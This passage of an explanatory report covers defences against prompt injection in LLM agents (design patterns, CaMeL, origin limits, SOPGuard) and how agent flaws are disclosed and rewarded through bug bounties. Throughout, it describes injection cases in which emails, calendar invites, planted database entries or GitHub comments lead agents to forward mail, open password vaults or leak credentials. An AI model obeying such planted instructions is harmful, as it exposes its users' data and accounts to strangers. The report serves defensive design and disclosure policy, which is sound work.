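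- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more kinds of harm, because C includes changes such as deleting a file.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam email telling it to forward the inbox to an attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. It also fails if the assistant runs in a test environment with no real data, or if it can send mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft.

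The rule is easy to apply during design, but Meta offers no measurements of attacks prevented or tasks lost. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't cover lesser harms, such as false information in the agent's answer. The supervision requirement is the weakest part, since an agent that needs all three properties may rely on a person who approves 97% of requests. Meta says the design can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

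### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the stricter principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six ways to build agents that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do | What the agent loses |
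|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Nothing through the results | Any request not on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model chooses its actions before it reads outside text | Change the details of an action, such as the body of an email | Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged | Tasks that don't divide neatly by document |
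| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads outside text | Distort the text that the reading model returns | Plans that depend on that text |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before anything runs | Change the data that the program handles | Steps the model couldn't foresee |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect the choice of action, but not the answer | Answers that need the original wording |

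Context minimisation is mainly for cases where the user is the attacker. The other patterns mostly protect the user from strangers.

The protection depends on which actions remain available. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that if an agent commits to a plan that only searches for files and moves them, an injection might still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

They apply the patterns to ten kinds of agent, including one for mail and calendars. They expect a fixed plan to make this assistant only slightly less useful, because strangers' emails should rarely decide which actions it takes. One of their example tasks is harder to secure, because the user asks the assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender requests. The plan can fix the recipient and the number of messages, but the sender still influences which information goes into the reply.

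### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known system based on code-then-execute. Suppose a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their manager. A planning model receives this request and a description of the tools, but not the calendar's contents. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, has a second model format the entries, and emails the result to the manager. The second model reads the entries but has no tools. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry might distort the schedule, but it can't add another email to the program.

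Even when an agent's plan is fixed, an email in that plan can still send private data to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore records where every value came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that before each tool call, ordinary software checks these records against policies and allows or denies the call. For instance, if the recipient's address came from a stranger's email, a policy could block a message containing the user's bank details.

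*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which a lead agent gives work to specialised agents, using 949 attack cases on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rates without CaMeL were 36.1% and 24.6%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though a stronger attacker might have found one that worked.

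Every attack that still succeeded did so because one agent included outside text in its instructions to another. The receiving agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the attacker's words. In one demonstration, a planted database entry led the system to email job applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent was following CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents send instructions and data separately, and no attack then succeeded.

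On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share that agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The planning model has to write code to handle results it hasn't seen, which stronger models apparently do better. Sending data separately lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average. These tests ran without policies about who may receive data, so they measure only the effect of the fixed plan. Adding policies could block more attacks, but also more legitimate tasks.

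*SecureClaw* (2026) reports another test, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. But CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the system that the paper proposes completed 59. Its developers ran the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL to their test, so another team might get a better score from CaMeL.

Planning ahead is harder for an agent that operates a screen, because it has to prepare for pop-ups, login pages and failed clicks. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model write a program with about 40 branches on average, versus four for simpler tool use. Their agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection. An attacker still couldn't add actions to the plan, but could sometimes influence which branch the agent took, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For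 example, an advert disguised as a cookie notice could lead the agent to a malicious website. Branch steering is hard to prevent with policies because a click on a screen, unlike a call to an email tool, has no fixed meaning.

### Limits by website

A browser can also limit which web origins its agent can access. In December 2025 Google announced that Chrome would restrict its agent to origins relevant to the task. The agent can read some of these origins but not act on them, and can both read and act on others (TechBriefly, 2025). While shopping, it might read product listings on one site and fill a basket on another, but have no access to the user's bank.

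A second model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. According to 9to5Google, it receives only a description of the action, not the page's content, so text on the page can't hijack it directly. Google says these layers make attacks difficult and costly. About two months after the announcement, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome's agent still read pages embedded from other sites. The limits may not have covered embedded pages, or may not yet have applied to the version they tested. A strict limit on origins also rules out tasks such as comparing prices across shops found through a search, unless the agent can add origins during the task.

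Wang and colleagues, who built the SOPBench benchmark, also designed a protection called SOPGuard. It labels everything the agent reads with the page's origin. If the agent summarises or combines data, the result keeps the labels of its sources. When the agent tries to write labelled data into a page with a different origin, the browser stops and asks the user for approval. The agent therefore can't put a bank balance into a Reddit comment without the user's approval, even if it has rewritten the balance as a sentence.

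In the browser BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced data-crossing violations to zero. The agent did about as well as before on four sets of ordinary tasks but took 2% to 6% longer.

Wang and colleagues' count of zero violations excludes transfers the user approved, so it would miss a leak that a careless user approves. But SOPGuard asks only when data is about to cross between sites, so people may read its warnings more carefully than a coding agent's constant requests. The labels are another weak point, because the agent's own model has to work out which sources a new piece of text came from. Attacks designed to confuse that step succeeded slightly more often than the original ones. SOPGuard also wouldn't stop theft within a single site, such as the attack on Instagram messages.

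### A mail and calendar assistant, one limit at a time

Suppose an assistant summarises its user's mail and books meetings. At first it has full access, so it can read, send and delete mail, change the calendar, invite anyone to a meeting, and open websites where the user is logged in. One malicious email could get it to forward the mailbox, use emailed login codes to take over other accounts, or cancel tomorrow's meetings. Each row of the table adds one limit to those above it.

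| Limit added | Harm that disappears | Task lost |
|---|---|---|
| No web access, and summaries in plain text without links or images | Leaks through web requests, and misuse of the user's other accounts | Checking a restaurant's opening hours or opening a link from the summary |
| Read-only access to mail | Emails sent in the user's name, and deleted messages | Replying to suggest another time, or tidying the inbox |
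| Permission to add calendar events but not change them | Cancelled or moved meetings | Rescheduling |
| Invitations only to colleagues | Private mail sent to outsiders in an invitation | Booking a meeting with a customer |
| Guests and title taken only from the user's request, with ordinary software choosing a free time | False or revealing invitations to colleagues | Booking the meetings that people ask for in their emails |

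The fourth row is easy to overlook. An assistant without permission to send email can still send text to strangers if it can invite them to meetings.

Even with all five limits in place, an attacker can still distort the summary. An email could make the assistant omit an urgent message or report a false deadline, and the user might act on the summary. No permission can prevent this, because the assistant's job is to read and summarize strangers' mail. The user can reduce the harm by opening the original message before doing anything important.

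The user can also recover some of the lost tasks by approving each one. For a customer meeting, the assistant could draft the invitation and show the user the recipient, time and full text before sending it. One or two such requests a day are far easier to read carefully than the dozens a coding agent can produce in an afternoon.

Splitting the work between two agents recovers more functionality. One reads the mail and writes summaries but can't change anything. The other can reschedule meetings and invite customers but never receives the text of an email. The user reads the summary and tells the second agent what to book, which takes a sentence of typing. The software must not pass the summary along automatically, because that would recreate the problem Peters-Gill and colleagues found.

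### Don't useful agents need broad access?

The main objection to all these limits is that they make agents much less useful. For example, people want an assistant to handle their email rather than just describe it. Anthropic argues that as agents become able to do the work of a person or even a team, people lose more by not using them. It reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although the most enthusiastic users may also be the most likely to turn it on, which could explain part of the difference. Meta accepts that its rule doesn't suit some of the uses people most want, such as agents that work in the background.

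An agent may need broad access over a year, but it rarely needs it all at once. Booking a flight requires a browser and a payment card, while sorting tax records requires private files but no internet connection. Software can grant access for each task and withdraw it afterwards. Limits can also make an agent more useful. Anthropic's sandbox, for example, removed most of the permission prompts that interrupted users. CaMeL reduced performance less for stronger models, so the performance lost by using a fixed plan may keep shrinking as models improve.

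Some tasks, such as answering customers or handling refund requests, require an agent to act on what a stranger writes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection. The owner can still limit the loss. If an agent may approve up to 50 refunds a day of up to $20 each, paid only to the card used for the purchase, it can wrongly refund no more than $1,000 a day. Many shops would accept that risk and could leave larger refunds to a person.

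## How are these flaws reported and fixed?

Researchers who find a way to hijack an agent usually follow coordinated disclosure, telling the vendor privately and publishing after a fix or an agreed period. EchoLeak went through every stage of this process, but few agent flaws follow it so closely.

| Stage | With ordinary software | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice | The researcher sends the vendor steps that reproduce the flaw | The researcher may not know which company is responsible |
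| Triage | The vendor's staff repeat the attack and judge how serious it is | The attack may work only some of the time |
| Fix | The vendor changes the code and the attack stops working | New training may only make the attack rarer |
| Public advisory | The vendor tells customers which versions have the flaw | Customers of a hosted model may have no version to check |
| CVE number and severity score | Security software can look for the flaw, and companies can decide what to patch first | The score leaves out the attack success rate |

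A CVE number identifies one flaw in a public catalogue. Large vendors usually assign the numbers for their own products, so they may never create an entry for behaviour they don't consider a flaw. A flaw's severity score runs from 0 to 10 and depends on how an attacker gets in, what help they need from the victim, and how much damage they could do.

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI. Companies without such a policy may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, for example, had patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code, though its policy didn't mention AI flaws.

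### Whose flaw is it?

An agent often combines one company's model, a second company's harness and a third company's service. After Zenity showed that a calendar invitation could lead Comet into a user's 1Password vault, 1Password attributed the root cause to Perplexity's model, according to TechIntelPro's *Zenity Discloses PleaseFix Flaws in Perplexity Comet*. That fairly described how the attack began, but 1Password's long unlocked sessions made the theft possible, and both companies changed their products.

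Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward reports to its developer or state which model they use and where to report its flaws. Microsoft similarly directs researchers who find a flaw in Copilot to OpenAI if the flaw is in OpenAI's model. A researcher outside both companies may find it hard to tell where the flaw is, since the same attack could succeed because the model followed a stranger's instructions or because the harness gave it too much access.

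Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) describes vendors that ruled prompt injection, website flaws, user error and browser security out of scope. It proposes following cloud computing, where providers and customers agree in advance on who secures what. Such an agreement would help with disputes like the one over Comet, but a customer can't take responsibility for a model that only its developer can retrain.

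### When is it fixed?

Suppose a new version of a model cuts an attack's success rate from 50% to 1%. If an attacker emails 1,000 people whose assistants read the message, the number of victims falls from about 500 to about 10. The update prevents nearly all the harm, but the flaw remains, and its severity score may stay the same because the score doesn't take success rate into account. A vendor and a researcher could reasonably disagree about whether the flaw has been fixed.

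A flaw's severity score can also depend on the user's settings, so one score may not fit every user. The security company Manifold found that other browser extensions could make Claude for Chrome read a user's mail and documents. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold rated the flaw high under the default settings but critical for users who had let Claude act without asking.

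Vendors also decline reports because the product is working as they intended. In the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, eight vendors excluded some AI flaws for lack of demonstrated impact, five for poor reproducibility, and seven because the behaviour was expected. For example, Claude Code has a mode in which it can edit any file in the project folder without asking, and other software may then run those files. In its bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic treats this as the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on. Developers who know about the risk can accept it, but many probably turn the mode on just to avoid interruptions.

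### What the bounty programmes pay for

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all run bug bounties, but their main programmes exclude ordinary jailbreaks. Their written policies treat prompt injection differently, though they may not always follow those policies in practice.

OpenAI has a safety bounty, separate from its bounty for conventional security flaws. It pays for reports of prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak private information (OpenAI, 2026). The maximum is $7,500 for a serious, consistently reproducible problem, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

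SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's programme, launched in October 2025, excludes prompt injection. Yet it pays for attacks that change a victim's account or leak their data, which successful injections against agents often do. Google therefore seems to exclude injections that only produce strange text and pay for many of those that cause harm. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, bonuses for a good or novel report can raise the maximum reward to $30,000.

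Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in October 2026, excludes injections that affect only the attacker. It also pays much less for incomplete reports. A critical flaw in the category "inference manipulation", which presumably covers many prompt injections, earns $8,000 if the report is complete and $800 if it is incomplete.

| Programme | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks | Proof required | Pay |
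|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety bounty | Included if it hijacks a victim's agent and causes harm | Excluded, apart from occasional private campaigns | The attack works at least half the time | Up to $7,500 |
| Anthropic, main bounty | No separate rule | Excluded, with a separate programme for the most general ones | A working demonstration that staff can reproduce | $100 if the report only leads to a change in documentation |
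| Google, AI bounty | Excluded by name, but many harmful results qualify | Excluded | A clear effect on security | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft, Copilot bounty | Included if it affects someone other than the attacker | Content problems usually earn nothing | The attack works on the latest version | $100 to $30,000 |

The maximum payments aren't directly comparable, because each programme covers different products and OpenAI's security bounty has its own rewards. Microsoft also ran a separate programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product that EchoLeak affected, for one month in 2026. It was open only to participants in a hacking event.

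This focus on results is common in the industry. Piao and colleagues found that when policies described flaws by the damage they cause, such as access to another customer's data, they accepted those flaws 91% of the time. Ten of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection accepted it, compared with three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks. These numbers are small, but the ranking makes sense for companies that want to pay only for problems they can verify.

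In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google gives two reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of its bounties. They typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. The difficulty of identifying duplicates applies to agents as much as to chatbots, but the argument about impact is weaker for agents, since the spies who misled Claude Code in 2025 did their damage on other organisations' networks.

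Anthropic pays for some jailbreaks through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which looks for universal jailbreaks, general techniques that reliably work whatever the user asks. An earlier round, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for one that defeated Anthropic's safeguards on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Limiting the bounty this way avoids some of the problem with duplicate reports, because a company can realistically investigate each universal jailbreak.

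### The cost of demanding proof

Vendors have good reason to ask for proof, because AI makes it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports about product flaws through its open-source bounty, which is separate from its AI bounty. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that invalid, AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers. In March, Google had warned about invented bugs, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. Anthropic reserves the right to close theoretical reports written by an AI or automated scanner.

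But strict rules also exclude useful research. OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report on Atlas because it lacked an end-to-end injection, although they had shown that the agent could carry data between websites. That finding was arguably more valuable than a working injection, since a vendor can limit an agent's access without predicting the next attack. A programme that pays only for complete attacks encourages researchers to spend their time on the wording of injections.

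### Fixed without an announcement

Security researcher Aonan Guan hijacked three agents that work on GitHub, made by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Guan attacked them through bug reports, comments and the titles of proposed code changes, and the agents revealed credentials they had access to. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that all three companies paid Guan, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE number.

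Guan reported the Anthropic flaw in October 2025. In November the company raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4, paid $100 and added a warning to its documentation. The payment was low for such a severe flaw, but it matches what Anthropic's later policy offers for reports that lead to a change in documentation. The company may have accepted that the attack was severe and still seen it as a risk for customers to manage. GitHub first called its flaw a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500 in March.

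Fixing a flaw without announcing it does customers little harm if the product runs entirely on the vendor's servers. But developers can keep using old versions of some agents for years, and without a CVE number for the flaw, their security software won't warn them. Customers who never hear about a flaw also can't check whether someone used it against them before the fix.

Guan later reported a hole in Claude Code's sandbox. According to *Even Claude agrees*, a press report from May 2026, Anthropic replied that it had already found the hole and released a fix on 31 March, three days before Guan reported it. The change was visible in Anthropic's public code, as the company pointed out, but few customers read a vendor's code changes looking for security fixes.

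### A quick fix and a refusal

Google took four days to fix the Gemini CLI flaw that Aikido found. By contrast, Anthropic classed Zenity's reports about Claude in Chrome as "informative", which on bug bounty platforms usually means the vendor plans no immediate fix, and the attacks still worked months later.

The two companies' attitudes may explain only part of this. Google could presumably solve its problem by changing one project's automated workflow. Anthropic would have had to restrict an agent meant to read its user's mail and act on websites, which customers would have noticed.

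Perplexity's response to the Comet attack on local files falls between the two. Zenity reported the attack on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity blocked the agent from opening files on its own. According to VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser*, Zenity found a way around the block on 27 January 2026, and Perplexity released another patch on 11 February. Zenity confirmed on 13 February, 114 days after its first report, that the attack no longer worked.

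That patch protected everyone, but some of the protections for 1Password users were off by default. Hackread's *PleaseFix Flaw Lets Hackers Access 1Password Vault via Comet AI Browser* reports the researchers' complaint that the protection was opt-in while "the risk is opt-out". People who never read security news are the least likely to change such a setting, so a vendor shouldn't count an optional protection as a complete fix.

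Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury doubts that a complete fix exists. In the company's announcement, he said, "This is not a bug. It is an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems." Vendors could use the same argument to refuse a report, but Perplexity's firm block on local files shows that a company can prevent one kind of damage even if the model remains easy to mislead.

Sometimes a vendor won't take part in coordinated disclosure, which is why Trail of Bits didn't name the browsers it had attacked. Other developers could still learn from its report, but users couldn't tell whether their own browser had been tested. In July 2026, Aaron Portnoy of the security company Mindgard instead named the product in *Cursor 0day*, calling full disclosure the only protection left against a flaw that nobody seemed interested in fixing.

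### Reports that reach more than one company

A private report normally goes to one vendor, but the same attack may work on several products. The LayerX game hijacked six products, and attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition often worked on other companies' models. A researcher who wants to warn every affected company has to find each one's reporting channel and follow its rules.

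*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., March 2025) proposes a common system for reporting AI flaws. Researchers would use a standard report form, companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith, and a Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to every affected developer and track what each one did (Stanford HAI, *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, 2025). The proposal covers many kinds of flaws besides security problems, including bias and false answers.

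The second recommendation addresses a real deterrent to research. In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists wrote that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited much safety research, so researchers risked losing their accounts or being taken to court. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter that March asking for legal protection. Some companies have since offered it. In the study by Piao and colleagues, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI promised some legal protection, compared with 18% of the others. Anthropic's promise, however, applies only if the company itself decides that the researcher acted in good faith.

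The coordination centre is harder to set up. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for many companies, supports coordinated reporting because flaws can carry over between systems, though HackerOne would probably also gain business from it. A centre would be an attractive target for criminals because it would hold details of many unfixed attacks, and companies that ignore private reports might ignore the centre too. In April 2025 the team was still building a prototype website and talking to possible partners.

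### Public incident databases

Incident databases collect cases after they become public. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from journalists, users and researchers, and people review each one. Piao and colleagues extracted 1,130 incidents from it, dating up to 2024. They warn that the database favours newsworthy cases and may miss security flaws that a vendor quietly fixed or an attacker used without being noticed.

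The OECD's monitor relies more on automation. Its entry on the Comet attack, *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft*, is labeled as AI-generated and carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. The entry counts the attack as an incident that "led to direct harm" because researchers had demonstrated it. But Zenity staged the attack, and the entry's explanation for the classification refers to "potential theft". The monitor made the same mistake with the Black Hat demonstrations.

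### Official bodies and legal duties

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models, mostly by agreement with the developers. Neither is a regulator, so they can't order a vendor to fix a browser, but their reports can lead to quick fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI said the US centre had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, combined with a hijacking attack, could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

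EU law requires companies to report some flaws and incidents. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company must generally notify its regulator if it leaks personal data in a way that puts people at risk. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers of software sold in the EU to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The makers have 24 hours to give a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major damage to property, to the European Commission's AI Office.

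US reporting duties are more scattered. Every state requires organizations to notify people about certain leaks of personal data, and publicly traded companies must disclose cyberattacks that matter to investors. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. These mainly involve deaths, injuries or catastrophic risks, so the theft of one user's mailbox wouldn't normally count.

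Almost all of these duties begin only when somebody has suffered harm or an attacker has used the flaw, so a researcher's demonstration usually triggers none of them, however serious the flaw is. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used EchoLeak against its customers, so under most of these rules it could have fixed the flaw without telling anyone.

### Publish early or wait?

The main argument for delaying publication is that criminals could learn about a flaw while users are still exposed. This argument is strongest when a patch is on its way, as it was for the flaw involving Comet's local files, because waiting a few weeks then does users little harm. Waiting longer is also reasonable if the same attack works on several companies' products and some of those companies haven't heard about it yet.

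People who favour early publication reply that vendors often act only under public pressure, and that users who know about a flaw can protect themselves, for instance by logging out of their accounts or turning the agent off. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, an essay from April 2025, goes further and argues that prompt injections are demonstrations of the risks vendors have chosen to take, not flaws to patch, and that organisations need to see them to make informed choices. It recommends disclosing weaknesses in an agent's architecture instead of specific prompts.

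The Cline case offers evidence both for and against publishing a flaw before it is fixed. Cline left Adnan Khan's private report unanswered for 39 days, but acted within half an hour after he published his findings. The unauthorised version of Cline's program appeared eight days later, so publication might have drawn the attacker's attention to Cline. But Khan had seen signs of tampering before he published, so someone had probably found the flaw already, and an earlier warning might have prevented the attack.

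Prompt injection may never be completely fixed, so it makes little sense to wait for a complete fix before disclosing a flaw. Anthropic asks researchers to say nothing about a flaw until it confirms in writing that they may, and its policy sets no deadline for doing so. A fixed deadline would be fairer to users. Once it passed, researchers could describe the flaw publicly without releasing the attack text. If a vendor has closed the report as intended behaviour, there is no patch to wait for, and its customers should know what the product will do.
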